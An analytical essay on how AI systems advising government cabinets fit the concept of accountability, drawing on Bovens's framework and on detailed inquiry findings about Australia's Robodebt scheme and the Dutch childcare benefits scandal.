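# Accountability when algorithmic systems advise executive government

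## What does it mean for an adviser to a government to be accountable?

Governments have always leaned on advisers: career officials, lawyers, economists, scientists. They now also use computer systems to score, sort and summarise, and the United Arab Emirates has made an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that takes a government's main decisions. In everyday speech "accountability" can stand for almost any virtue in public life. Scholars of government often use it more narrowly, for a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. It is hard to fit an AI cabinet adviser into that relation. (The term here means an AI system whose output goes before ministers to inform collective decisions, without a vote.)

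Human advisers are also hard to fit into the idea of accountability, because ministers make the decisions and answer for them. But a minister reading a paper about another minister's portfolio may know only from that paper whether the proposal is lawful, what it will cost and whom it will hurt. If the paper is wrong, the decision will probably be wrong too, and the ministers can then plead ignorance while the adviser points out that the decision was theirs.

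### How advice reaches a cabinet

Australia publishes its cabinet procedure in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* (2026). A proposal usually begins with officials, who draft a cabinet submission, the document ministers rely on to approve it collectively. The submission must set out the decision sought, the benefits, risks and cost, how the department would carry out the policy, and whether the law must change. In the budget process, it contains New Policy Proposals, which are the costed items. The department is headed by a secretary, a full-time public servant. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists the secretary's first role as "principal official policy adviser to the minister".

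The minister sponsors the submission and takes full responsibility for the proposal, even if officials did all the detailed work. Officials may not circulate a draft to other departments until the minister approves it.

Other departments see the paper twice. They receive an exposure draft at least ten business days before the meeting and send comments only to the sponsoring minister and department. Five business days before the meeting, they receive a near-final version and write "coordination comments" of no more than half a page. Ministers and their staff do not clear these comments, which go to the cabinet in the final submission. If a department misses the deadline, the unit that runs the process may enter a nil comment for it, so a nil comment can mean either that the department agreed or that it was late. Ministers get the final paper three business days before they meet.

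Usually the only officials who sit in on cabinet meetings are notetakers, so the people who produced the figures are not there to answer questions about them. The ministers' decision binds the whole government, including members who were absent or opposed, and a cabinet minister who cannot defend it in public has to resign. Cabinet confidentiality, which keeps papers and discussions secret for a period, lets ministers argue freely before they decide.

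The last step is the minister's answer to parliament. The minister relies on the same department for the facts, since the secretary's legal responsibilities include helping the minister supply parliament with factual information. A mistake made low in the department can therefore reach the cabinet, and later parliament, with a minister's authority behind it, even if nobody lied.

### The parts of accountability

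Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out the narrow definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about whether European Union institutions answer to anyone. He thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted a definition researchers could check against real arrangements.

Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires an actor, the official or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and a forum that the actor has to face, such as a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must be obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. Putting information on a website is transparency, which Bovens counts as only a prerequisite for accountability. The forum must be able to ask whether the information is adequate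 and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because many ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against government, cannot punish anybody but still get wrongs put right. Consequences can include a fine, a resignation, or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

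Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta. Under its clause 61, any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, restates the relation and makes explicit that the forum needs standards to judge against. It treats the relation as absent if any element is missing. This test is demanding for advice because people can disagree for years about whether a briefing was good, whereas a benefit payment is either correct under the rules or it isn't.

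In parliamentary systems, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to a cabinet, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, with officials answering to ministers and ministers to parliament. The great advantage of this arrangement, known as ministerial responsibility, is that parliament always knows whom to call. The drawback is that the lower ranks, in Bovens's words, "hide behind the broad shoulders of the minister". An adviser's accountability is thus mostly indirect, and it is limited by the minister's ability and willingness to find out what happened at lower levels.

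### A departmental secretary and a software system

A secretary fits the definition reasonably well. The Governor-General appoints secretaries on the prime minister's recommendation, usually for five years. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Secretaries Performance Framework*, the head of that department and the Australian Public Service Commissioner review each secretary every year, seek ministers' views and report to the prime minister. Secretaries get no bonuses, and performance does not change their pay grade, but they can lose their reputation, the chance of reappointment, and their standing under the code of conduct that applies to all public servants. But an annual review focused on a few current priorities seems poorly suited to catching advice that turns out wrong three years later, when the secretary may have moved on.

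Software looks quite different when set against the same parts.

| Part | Departmental secretary | Software system on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A named person with duties in statute | A product, with a supplier, an operator and a user behind it |
| Forum | The minister, the reviewers and, through the minister, parliament | Whoever happens to be using it, unless a rule names someone |
| Duty to explain | Must keep the minister well informed | None; it produces text on request |
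| Questioning | The forum can ask what the secretary knew, and when | The forum can ask, but the reply may not give the real basis of the output |
| Judgement | Yearly review; code of conduct | People can test the output against evidence |
| Consequences | Reputation, reappointment, discipline | Others can alter or remove it; it has nothing to lose |

The questioning row is easy to misread because a language model will answer any number of questions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such a system as the source of its own explanation, because its words are not guaranteed to reflect what produced the output, and fluent text can sound authoritative even when they don't. A secretary can also give a false account, but the forum can compare it with emails and other witnesses' accounts, and the secretary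 has reason to fear being caught.

Software does not fear punishment as people do. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that bureaucracies keep order among their members because people reliably mind losing rank, income or liberty. A developer can make a program respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove the response or delete the memory it depends on. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that an artificial agent could be accountable without being responsible, and that people could censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these are simply take-downs, and compare them to swatting a fly.

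Kun's account gives the Floridi and Sanders side more support than that reply allows. He treats better future conduct as the aim of accountability and ends his model of the process with "updates to AI agent". If retraining fixes the advice, it may not matter whether anything felt punished, but somebody still has to order the retraining, pay for it and explain why it did not happen sooner. In Kun's definition, the forum puts its questions about the AI "to a responsible party". Bovens also separates control, which means having power over something, from accountability, which works through explanation to a forum. Switching off a bad adviser is a form of control and may be the right thing to do, but it leaves parliament with no one to question.

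The actor in an accountability relation has to be a person or an organisation, even when the advice came from a machine. If people credit the machine with a moral standing it lacks, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", a structure in which responsibility is lost. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how institutions and suppliers design systems, and that better design can prevent them.

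### Deciding, supporting a decision and advising on policy

Most of the law and research on algorithms in government concerns individual cases. In automated decision-making, a computer system makes an official decision, or takes the steps that settle it, without a person deciding the case. In Australia, a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, traces planned wider rules to the Royal Commission into Robodebt, the scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by computer. In 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds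 move to regulate automated decision-making*.

In decision support, the system supplies a score, summary or recommendation and a person decides. As Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a system that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text, which raise different problems. Decision support can also come close to automation in practice, as when an official has five minutes per file and always follows the score.

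Policy advice is about the rule itself. It might propose a new way to check welfare recipients' incomes or estimate how much the change would save, but it involves no applicant or decision letter. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells ministers that the cabinet cannot make a decision that a statute gives to a particular person, so what the cabinet approves takes effect later, through legislation or other people's decisions. The requirement of express legislative authority therefore does not apply to a system that only advises the cabinet, although a single piece of its advice can affect every case that officials decide afterwards.

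### Three ways it goes wrong

*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, includes a second-hand but usefully ordinary example of the failures that matter most here. An interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". She read it and noticed the mistake, but the interviewee said that otherwise the client might not have received the right care plan.

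**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led a person to reject it. The social worker had that evidence in the assessment itself, so she would have shown automation bias if she had trusted the summary over it.

**Responsibility diffusion** occurs when so many people and systems contribute to a decision that nobody can fairly be held to answer for the whole. Bovens describes an older form, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. AI adds more contributors. If the wrong care plan had gone out, the social worker, the manager who approved the tool, the council that bought it and the company that built it would each have had a partial defence.

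**Contestability** is the practical ability to learn of a decision and the reasons for it, dispute it before someone independent, and have it corrected. A right of appeal would have been of little use to the client unless they first discovered that the plan was based on a faulty summary.

### Why welfare inquiries are the best evidence

Outsiders can rarely watch any of this happen inside a cabinet. Australian freedom of information law exempts cabinet documents, and governments can also cite cabinet confidentiality to resist courts and parliament. The inquiries into automated welfare in Australia and the Netherlands got further because they had legal powers to obtain documents and to question witnesses, including ministers, about what ministers had been told. Voluntary cooperation would not have been enough. Announcing a bill to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers, the then Attorney-General,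 Mark Dreyfus, said the Royal Commission had found that some officials and agencies behaved in ways "designed to mislead the Ombudsman", as iTnews reported in *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The evidence is skewed because governments set up inquiries after disasters, so it includes few cases where an official caught the error in time. It also comes from systems that dealt with claimants, while in both countries people advised the ministers.

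## How did an unlawful debt scheme get through the Australian cabinet?

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments, many of which had never happened. The Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy and legislation, shared responsibility for the scheme with the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and pursued debts. Human Services officials devised the scheme, and Social Services officials objected that it was unlawful. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved it based on a paper that omitted both the scheme's method and the objection.

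Two public bodies have since worked out how that happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in July 2023. It also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. The Commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), is especially detailed on the advice itself, because the investigators had the Royal Commission's documents and could question 39 witnesses about them in private hearings. The witnesses were trying to remember events from ten years earlier, so the emails of the time are usually better evidence than the testimony.

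### The calculation

Under Australian social security law, wages reduce a person's benefit in the fortnight in which the person earns or receives them. Tax records were less detailed, because employers gave the tax office only a total for the whole period of employment. When Human Services compared those totals with what recipients had declared, it found about 260,000 mismatches in 2013–14, but it had the staff to review only about 30,000 a year. By October 2014 it had a backlog of 866,857 mismatches from three financial years.

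Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch would usually ask the recipient and the employer for details, and would fall back on an average only if that failed. The new scheme made the average the starting point:

1. Take the recipient's income for the year from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treat the result as what the person earned in each. This is income averaging, which officials often called "smoothing".
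3. Compare the average with the income that the recipient declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the recipient to prove that the declaration was right.
5. If the recipient does not, recalculate the benefit from the average and demand the difference.

Take an illustrative case with a simplified benefit rule. A casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The work then dries up, and she spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly declaring that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging puts $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the inferred overpayment is:

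($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 per fortnight

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,850. She actually owes nothing.

The average also understates her wages in the months when she was working, but this doesn't help her, because she received no benefit then. Andrew Whitecross, a Social Services manager, told Human Services in January 2015 that averages could at most flag possible discrepancies, and only for people who were on benefit for the whole period the tax data covered.

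Human Services planned to spread the pay over whatever employment period the employer had reported, so the example assumes that the employer listed the woman as employed all year. Exact dates would have removed her false debt, but some people whose hours varied within a single job would still have faced one.

Human Services had some warning of this in its own figures. In November 2014 its staff tried the method on tax data for 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94 per cent of cases. An internal paper the following month put the increase in debts from averaging at 13 per cent. Neither figure measures how many debts were false. The second should have made someone ask where the extra money came from, but inflated debts look like larger savings in a budget costing.

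### From the first objection to the minister's desk

Social Services officials disliked the idea when Human Services described it to them in October 2014. One later testified that she had found it risible, and another that it had made him want to swear, but neither said so to Human Services. On 7 November a policy officer at Social Services advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. The department's lawyers did not give formal advice until 18 December, when they wrote in a single sentence that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The Christmas shutdown was beginning, and nobody passed the advice on to Human Services.

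Five days later Scott Morrison, a future prime minister, became Minister for Social Services. He soon asked Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending. Her officials put averaging first on their list, with estimated savings of $1.2 billion.

This time Social Services objected, writing to Human Services on 20 January 2015 that the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation". Two days later Whitecross repeated the criticisms by telephone to Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager in charge. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute them, but replied that Human Services lacked the resources for the checks Whitecross wanted and that leaving out the doubtful cases would make the savings fall short. That afternoon Withnell sent his superior, the deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, a new draft of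 the proposal that did not mention averaging or new legislation.

Social Services got its advice that the scheme would need legislative change back in, but the description of averaging was still missing. The advice appeared on page 10 of the minute, a formal brief for the minister's decision, which Human Services finished on 12 February. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, allowing the departments to develop the proposal and keep working together on the legal question.

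Human Services officials did not ask their own lawyers the central question, whether averaging was lawful. In January the lawyers answered three questions about online notices and automatic updates. On 22 January a staff member drafted an email asking whether averaging was lawful, but her director, Jason Ryman, replied: "Just hold on this at the moment. I think we are very safe".

Human Services had used income averages for decades as a last resort. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Ryman and his immediate superior, Scott Britton, honestly believed the new scheme was no different in principle. But officers had previously averaged income only after looking for the real figures and failing to find them, whereas the new scheme allowed averaging simply because a recipient had not replied. The Commission put the mistake down partly to widespread ignorance of social security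 law in the branch that designed the scheme.

### How the objection dropped out

Around 26 February Golightly told Serena Wilson, her counterpart at Social Services, that Morrison wanted to go ahead without legislation. Wilson consulted her staff and told Golightly the department's "bottom line" was that the way of calculating income could not change unless parliament changed the law.

It is doubtful that Morrison ever expressed such a wish. He denied it under oath, and none of the officials who testified in the later investigation had heard it from him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that senior officials assumed a proposal needing a bill would struggle because the government did not control the Senate. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, also wrote "what can we do [without] having to legislate" in a note from a call with Golightly on 2 February.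 Whatever its origin, the supposed wish reached Social Services as if it were the minister's instruction.

On the morning of 27 February, Withnell met two Social Services managers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then went back to his office and had the draft cabinet paper changed to match. The change removed a sentence about income "equally distributed over the duration of employment". Its replacement, "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", reached the cabinet committee almost unchanged. His staff stated in the checklist at the end of the draft that the proposal needed no legislation. The proposal still relied on averaging, and the projected savings, which depended on it, stayed the same.

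Some Social Services staff remained suspicious. A department lawyer advised on 4 March that the wider package of welfare measures clearly needed at least some new legislation. The next morning Kimber emailed Human Services that the cabinet paper had to indicate this. Britton acknowledged the email, but nobody changed the paper. An earlier warning had sat with a budget officer for three days, and another apparently never arrived.

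On 6 March Human Services received advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, that the spending in the proposal needed no legislation. The advice may have looked reassuring, but it concerned the government's power to spend money and had no bearing on how the law required officials to calculate a benefit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought Britton and Ryman might have misread the advice, though Ryman testified that he had understood its limits.

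By 24 March, the day before the meeting, Social Services' own list of possible law changes no longer mentioned the legal obstacle to averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the officials involved, or someone above them, had accepted the Human Services view or stopped resisting it. It could not establish exactly who changed the department's position, or when. This gap in the evidence is serious because the department's objection was the main thing keeping the scheme from cabinet.

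### What the cabinet committee saw

The Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that settles budget proposals, met on 25 March 2015. Averaging was part of one of the 51 proposals in the Social Services submission. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had asked for that proposal to be at most three pages, plus the checklist.

Most ministers were unlikely to read even three pages. For spending proposals, the committee worked from a "green brief", in which the Department of Finance summarised each proposal and gave its own view. According to Morrison, ministers concentrated on these summaries in meetings that lasted four to six hours, for weeks on end. The minister responsible would comment on a proposal, the others would discuss it, and they would say yes or no.

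The committee approved the scheme on the basis that it needed no new law. The talking points officials had prepared for Morrison and Payne did not mention averaging or legislation.

Other departments had seen the paper during the usual consultation, which should have been a safeguard. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reasoned that the Department of Finance, in particular, must have understood that the savings came from averaging. Even if it did, its officials would have needed to know more about social security law than the paper implied was necessary to see the legal problem. The day before the meeting, a Social Services manager noted that Finance opposed the measure, but he gave no reason, so it is hard to count his note as a warning about legality.

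### Misleading the Ombudsman

Human Services began with a pilot and then expanded the scheme. In December 2015 the government announced that the scheme would cover two more years of tax data, to save a further $1.3 billion. Kimber asked Wilson whether they should raise concerns with the minister, who by then was Christian Porter. By her own account, Wilson answered that the "Government wants to do it".

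By the end of 2016 the scheme was getting heavy news coverage. In January 2017 Human Services paused it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry on his own initiative. Social Services got a second legal advice that month, which supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission later found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received on averaging. Officials drafted a reply that referred to both the 2014 advice and the new one. Between 11 am and 4:21 pm on 23 February, somebody removed the 2014 advice from the draft. No witness could remember doing it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that it was probably Wilson, who conceded this when shown the emails.

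The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically for the earlier advice. On 1 March Social Services supplied it, along with an explanation that Wilson had approved. According to the explanation, Human Services had adjusted the process to address Social Services' concerns, so legislation was no longer necessary. That was misleading because averaging was still central to the scheme. Wilson also knew that the explanation did not match her own reason for dropping the objection in 2015, when she had believed there would be no averaging at all.

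In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and Human Services resumed it. The misleading letter was an attempt to deceive the Ombudsman, but it is much less clear that it caused this result. The Ombudsman's staff had already written an appendix to their draft report that described the averaging accurately and correctly concluded that no statute authorised it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no explanation for the removal.

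### How the scheme ended and what it cost

The scheme ran for more than two years after that, although some recipients won their cases before a tribunal. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal opinions, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. Two months later, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

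Published figures for the size of the scheme count different things. The 866,857 in the cabinet paper was the number of people whose records did not match, many of whom owed nothing. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the class action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had wrongly asserted debts against about 433,000 people. It had demanded at least $1.76 billion in total and recovered about $751 million, from about 381,000 people.

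The Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at about $565 million ($971 million in costs less some $406 million in savings), although the cabinet committee had expected a large saving. That figure leaves out the scheme's effects on the people who received the demands. It also predates the government's 2025 agreement to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

### What the two commissions found about individuals

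The Royal Commission named the six people in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the new anti-corruption body decided not to investigate any of them. After people complained, the body's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, then reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation.

The two bodies also had different tasks. The Royal Commission had to explain how the scheme came about, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether each person's conduct was corrupt under its statute, which here meant a dishonest or improper use of official duties. Bad administration alone, however serious, did not meet that test, so the anti-corruption body could clear people without approving of their work.

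| Person | Finding in 2023 | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the cabinet paper left out averaging and the legal problem, and helped word it | Corrupt: deliberately misled Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: deliberately misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman |
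| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal case in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee; acted to keep the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
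| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed the cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | Not corrupt |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission was satisfied that Withnell had lied to Social Services about averaging, but not that he meant to deceive the cabinet committee. He may have come to believe, as Ryman and Britton did, that the scheme needed no legislation. Either way, the ministers received the wording he had devised for Social Services.

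In his defence, he testified that the revised proposal had dropped automatic averaging and that nobody had yet worked out what would replace it. Under questioning, he agreed that presenting such a plan to ministers as complete and costed would have been a gross deception of the cabinet. The Commission decided that his account of the revised proposal was a lie.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that Withnell, a senior official with a long and respectable career, most likely did this because he was too worn down to stand up to Golightly. He described exhaustion and relentless pressure, and several witnesses described her as a bully to whom few dared bring bad news. The commission also suspected at times that she had told him to deceive Social Services, but found no evidence of it. Golightly died before either commission could question her, so the only evidence of her side of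 these conversations comes from emails and the memories of people with reasons to blame her.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both officials had already retired from the public service. They had to explain themselves to a body that could judge them, which many officials never have to do, but the main consequence was a finding published eleven years after the cabinet decision.

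### Should the minister have asked?

The two commissions disagreed most sharply about whether Morrison should have noticed that the cabinet paper was misleading. Both accepted that it was misleading and that he did not write the misleading words.

The Royal Commission relied on the *Cabinet Handbook* in force at the time, which made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of the advice they brought to cabinet. In February Morrison had signed a minute recording Social Services' advice that the scheme needed new legislation. In March his own submission indicated that it needed none and did not explain the change. The Royal Commission found that he understood that the scheme used averaging. It thought he was bound to ask why his department had reversed its advice, and concluded that he "chose not to inquire".

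The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that a minister answers to the cabinet for his department's failures, but it treated personal dishonesty as a separate matter. In its view, the February minute only gave permission to develop an idea, and departments often disagree at that stage before settling their differences. The cabinet paper was their final advice, and ministers regarded it as a signed assurance from the departments' secretaries that its contents were accurate, complete and lawful. Morrison was not a lawyer, he had 51 proposals of his own to get through the committee in about six weeks, and other departments had checked the paper. He swore that he had seen no relevant inconsistency between the minute and the cabinet paper, and the Commission believed him. It added that an experienced politician who suspected a deception would probably have spoken up, given the political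 damage if it came out later.

The argument seems right about honesty. Neither body produced direct evidence that Morrison suspected anything, and the workload makes an oversight easy to believe. The argument is weaker on whether asking would have helped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission imagined the question going from Morrison to Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, then to Wilson and on to Kimber. It thought the likely answer was that the department now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Morrison could reasonably have accepted that.

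But the Commission also found that Wilson believed at the time that averaging had been dropped. The Royal Commission thought she would have told Morrison so, and if he understood the scheme as well as it found he did, he would have known that something was wrong. The evidence about Kimber is no stronger. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concludes in one passage that he and McBride probably still did not know about the averaging in August 2015, and in another that they could not have doubted it by 25 March. The reassuring answer it predicts also closely resembles what Social Services told the Ombudsman in 2017, in the letter the Commission found misleading.

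A single question might therefore have exposed the problem or produced another confident, wrong answer, depending on who replied. Ministers relied on Pratt's signature as assurance. Wilson, the deputy secretary under him, relied in turn on what she took to be a spoken promise from Golightly, and on a sentence that Withnell had put into the paper to mislead her department.

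## Why did Dutch ministers not see the harm done by their childcare benefits system?

For about a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded ruinous repayments of childcare benefits from parents, often over small paperwork errors, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Officials adopted most of the harshest practices themselves, and ministers heard about them in fragments, years apart. Australian ministers, by contrast, received Robodebt as one proposal in a misleading paper.

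A committee of MPs questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. It published its findings a month later in the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Parliament had mainly asked what ministers knew, so the committee did not examine the role of junior officials and gave little attention to the software.

### Who got checked

Since 2005, parents in the Netherlands have been able to claim a childcare allowance, which is larger for people on lower incomes. They pay part of the cost themselves, called the personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the policy. The Benefits department of the tax authority, which was part of the Ministry of Finance, paid the money out and recovered it.

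The department paid in advance and checked later. Until 2011 its computer system was so inadequate that a check could come five years after the award, when the parents had already spent the money on childcare.

In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected Dutch housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, promised more checks before payment. A newer computer system made this possible by using a risk-classification model to select suspect applications. The self-learning model derived its own rules from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents.

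The model was decision support, since an official still decided each case. It was not strictly a fraud detector, because an "incorrect" application could be an honest mistake. One of its indicators was Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality, from at least March 2016 to October 2018, was improper and discriminatory. Risk profiles and blacklists were outside the parliamentary committee's remit, so it made no finding of its own on this and could not say how many of the ruined parents the model had picked out.

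Many parents came under suspicion in another way. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue intermediaries such as childminding agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. These cases began with tips, for instance from municipal health inspectors, according to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), a study commissioned by the Ministry of Finance. If the team suspected an agency, the Benefits department could stop payments to every family using it before checking any of them individually. Sometimes it stopped them before the parents' deadline for sending evidence had passed.

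Senior officials assumed, without figures to support it, that about 80 per cent of the parents in such a group were in the wrong. In CAF 11, the case that later exposed the practice, the authorities found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department pursued the parents anyway.

### Why a small error cost a year's allowance

The checks ruined parents because of the department's "all or nothing" rule. If a signature was missing, or the parents had not paid their full contribution, the department reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. Even a bad way of selecting parents would not have ruined honest ones if a check had meant only some paperwork and a delay, which is roughly what Weekers told parliament to expect.

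Marseille, a law professor, gave the committee the example of a parent who receives €10,000 and cannot account for 10 per cent of the personal contribution. A proportionate rule would reclaim 10 per cent of the allowance, or €1,000, but the department reclaimed all €10,000.

The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the department consulted the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, who recommended assessing each case individually and setting a lower allowance where necessary, but said the strict reading could also be argued. The department chose the strict reading without putting the choice to ministers. It then defended that reading before the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld it until October 2019.

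Parents unable to repay could normally get a repayment plan based on their means, with no further instalments due after two years. If officials thought the debt probably came from malice or gross negligence, they refused the plan and demanded the full debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. Parents who fell behind could lose their car or home.

The department applied this label to about 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, sometimes only because they were late to report that the childcare had ended. In a later random check, 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020.

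The rules were so complicated that a close check was likely to find a mistake. According to a project proposal at Social Affairs, most childminding agencies had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets. For many parents, being selected for a check must have been close to a punishment. A model that selected parents unfairly would also have distributed the debts unfairly, but under these rules even random selection would have ruined people.

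In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. It argued, in effect, that the department made so many payments that it had to handle them mechanically, and that exceptions would get in the way. MPs drafted an amendment to add the clause but never voted on it.

The department also had a financial reason to find errors. Under a "business case" drawn up in 2013, it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn the money back by reducing incorrect awards. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department, testified that the savings came from regular work, such as turning down applicants with no entitlement. But in December 2018, on her second day in the job, his successor Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone handling 1,950 objections to decisions by six weeks,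 because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on checks to meet the target.

### What each minister heard

Weekers had early doubts about full reclaims. In October 2012 officials warned him about the parents who had used De Appelbloesem, an agency whose clients often paid no personal contribution. There were probably many of these parents, and full repayment would cost each of them about a year's salary. Weekers wanted to recover only the unpaid contributions, and in December he agreed to a plan to do so. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery in a similar case. His officials then advised him that full recovery was the only legal option left, and he gave way. He testified that he did not know the department was stopping payments to whole groups of parents, or how readily it accused people of malice.

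As Minister of Social Affairs from 2012, Lodewijk Asscher was responsible for the childcare law. In February 2013 he received a memo asking whether to close a loophole involving gifts between parents and childminders. It also mentioned that the repayments were a bitter blow to parents, and that the tax authority specifically wanted him to see the decision to demand them. Asscher dealt with the loophole, but later told the committee, "I should have questioned more thoroughly." Victims wrote to him later in 2013 and in 2014, but he still had no clear idea how many parents were affected. He also approved a project to force bad childminding agencies out of business, without realising that it would do so largely by cutting off parents' payments.

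**Eric Wiebes** succeeded Weekers in early 2014. Late that year, officials told him that the all-or-nothing rule could cause parents serious financial problems, and proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. He agreed, and was prepared to raise it with Asscher if the two ministries could not agree. They did not, but his officials never came back to him and he gave it no further thought. In 2015 the tax authority's leaders noted on their action list that they should involve politicians in the "dilemma" of the innocent 20 per cent. The item stayed on the list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes could not remember hearing about it.

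**Menno Snel**, who succeeded Wiebes in October 2017, had more information than Wiebes because the National Ombudsman had just published a highly critical report on CAF 11. Snel thought CAF 11 was an isolated case that officials were already putting right, and did not ask whether there were others. In June 2019 he learned that the department had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters, but he let compulsory collection continue in other CAF cases until parliament insisted in November that he stop it.

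**Tamara van Ark**, who took charge of childcare policy in the same month Snel took office, noticed the large number of repayment demands but regarded them as normal for a system that paid in advance. In October 2019 she and Snel decided to end the all-or-nothing rule, and a proportionate one replaced it that December.

Mark Rutte, the prime minister, chaired a ministerial committee on fraud from 2013. The committee called for a hard line on fraud and a business case for every new measure. It later added that officials should distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, but it did not specifically discuss how the Benefits department worked. Rutte and the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, testified that they learned more and more about the problems from May 2019.

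Weekers and Wiebes blamed a "layer of loam" in the tax authority that information could not get through. This is partly true, since a memo about €192 million in outstanding claims against people labelled malicious or negligent never reached Snel. But the explanation also suits the ministers, and it is incomplete. Weekers, Asscher and Wiebes all knew that some parents owed crushing sums, but they did not know how many, and none of them pressed for an answer.

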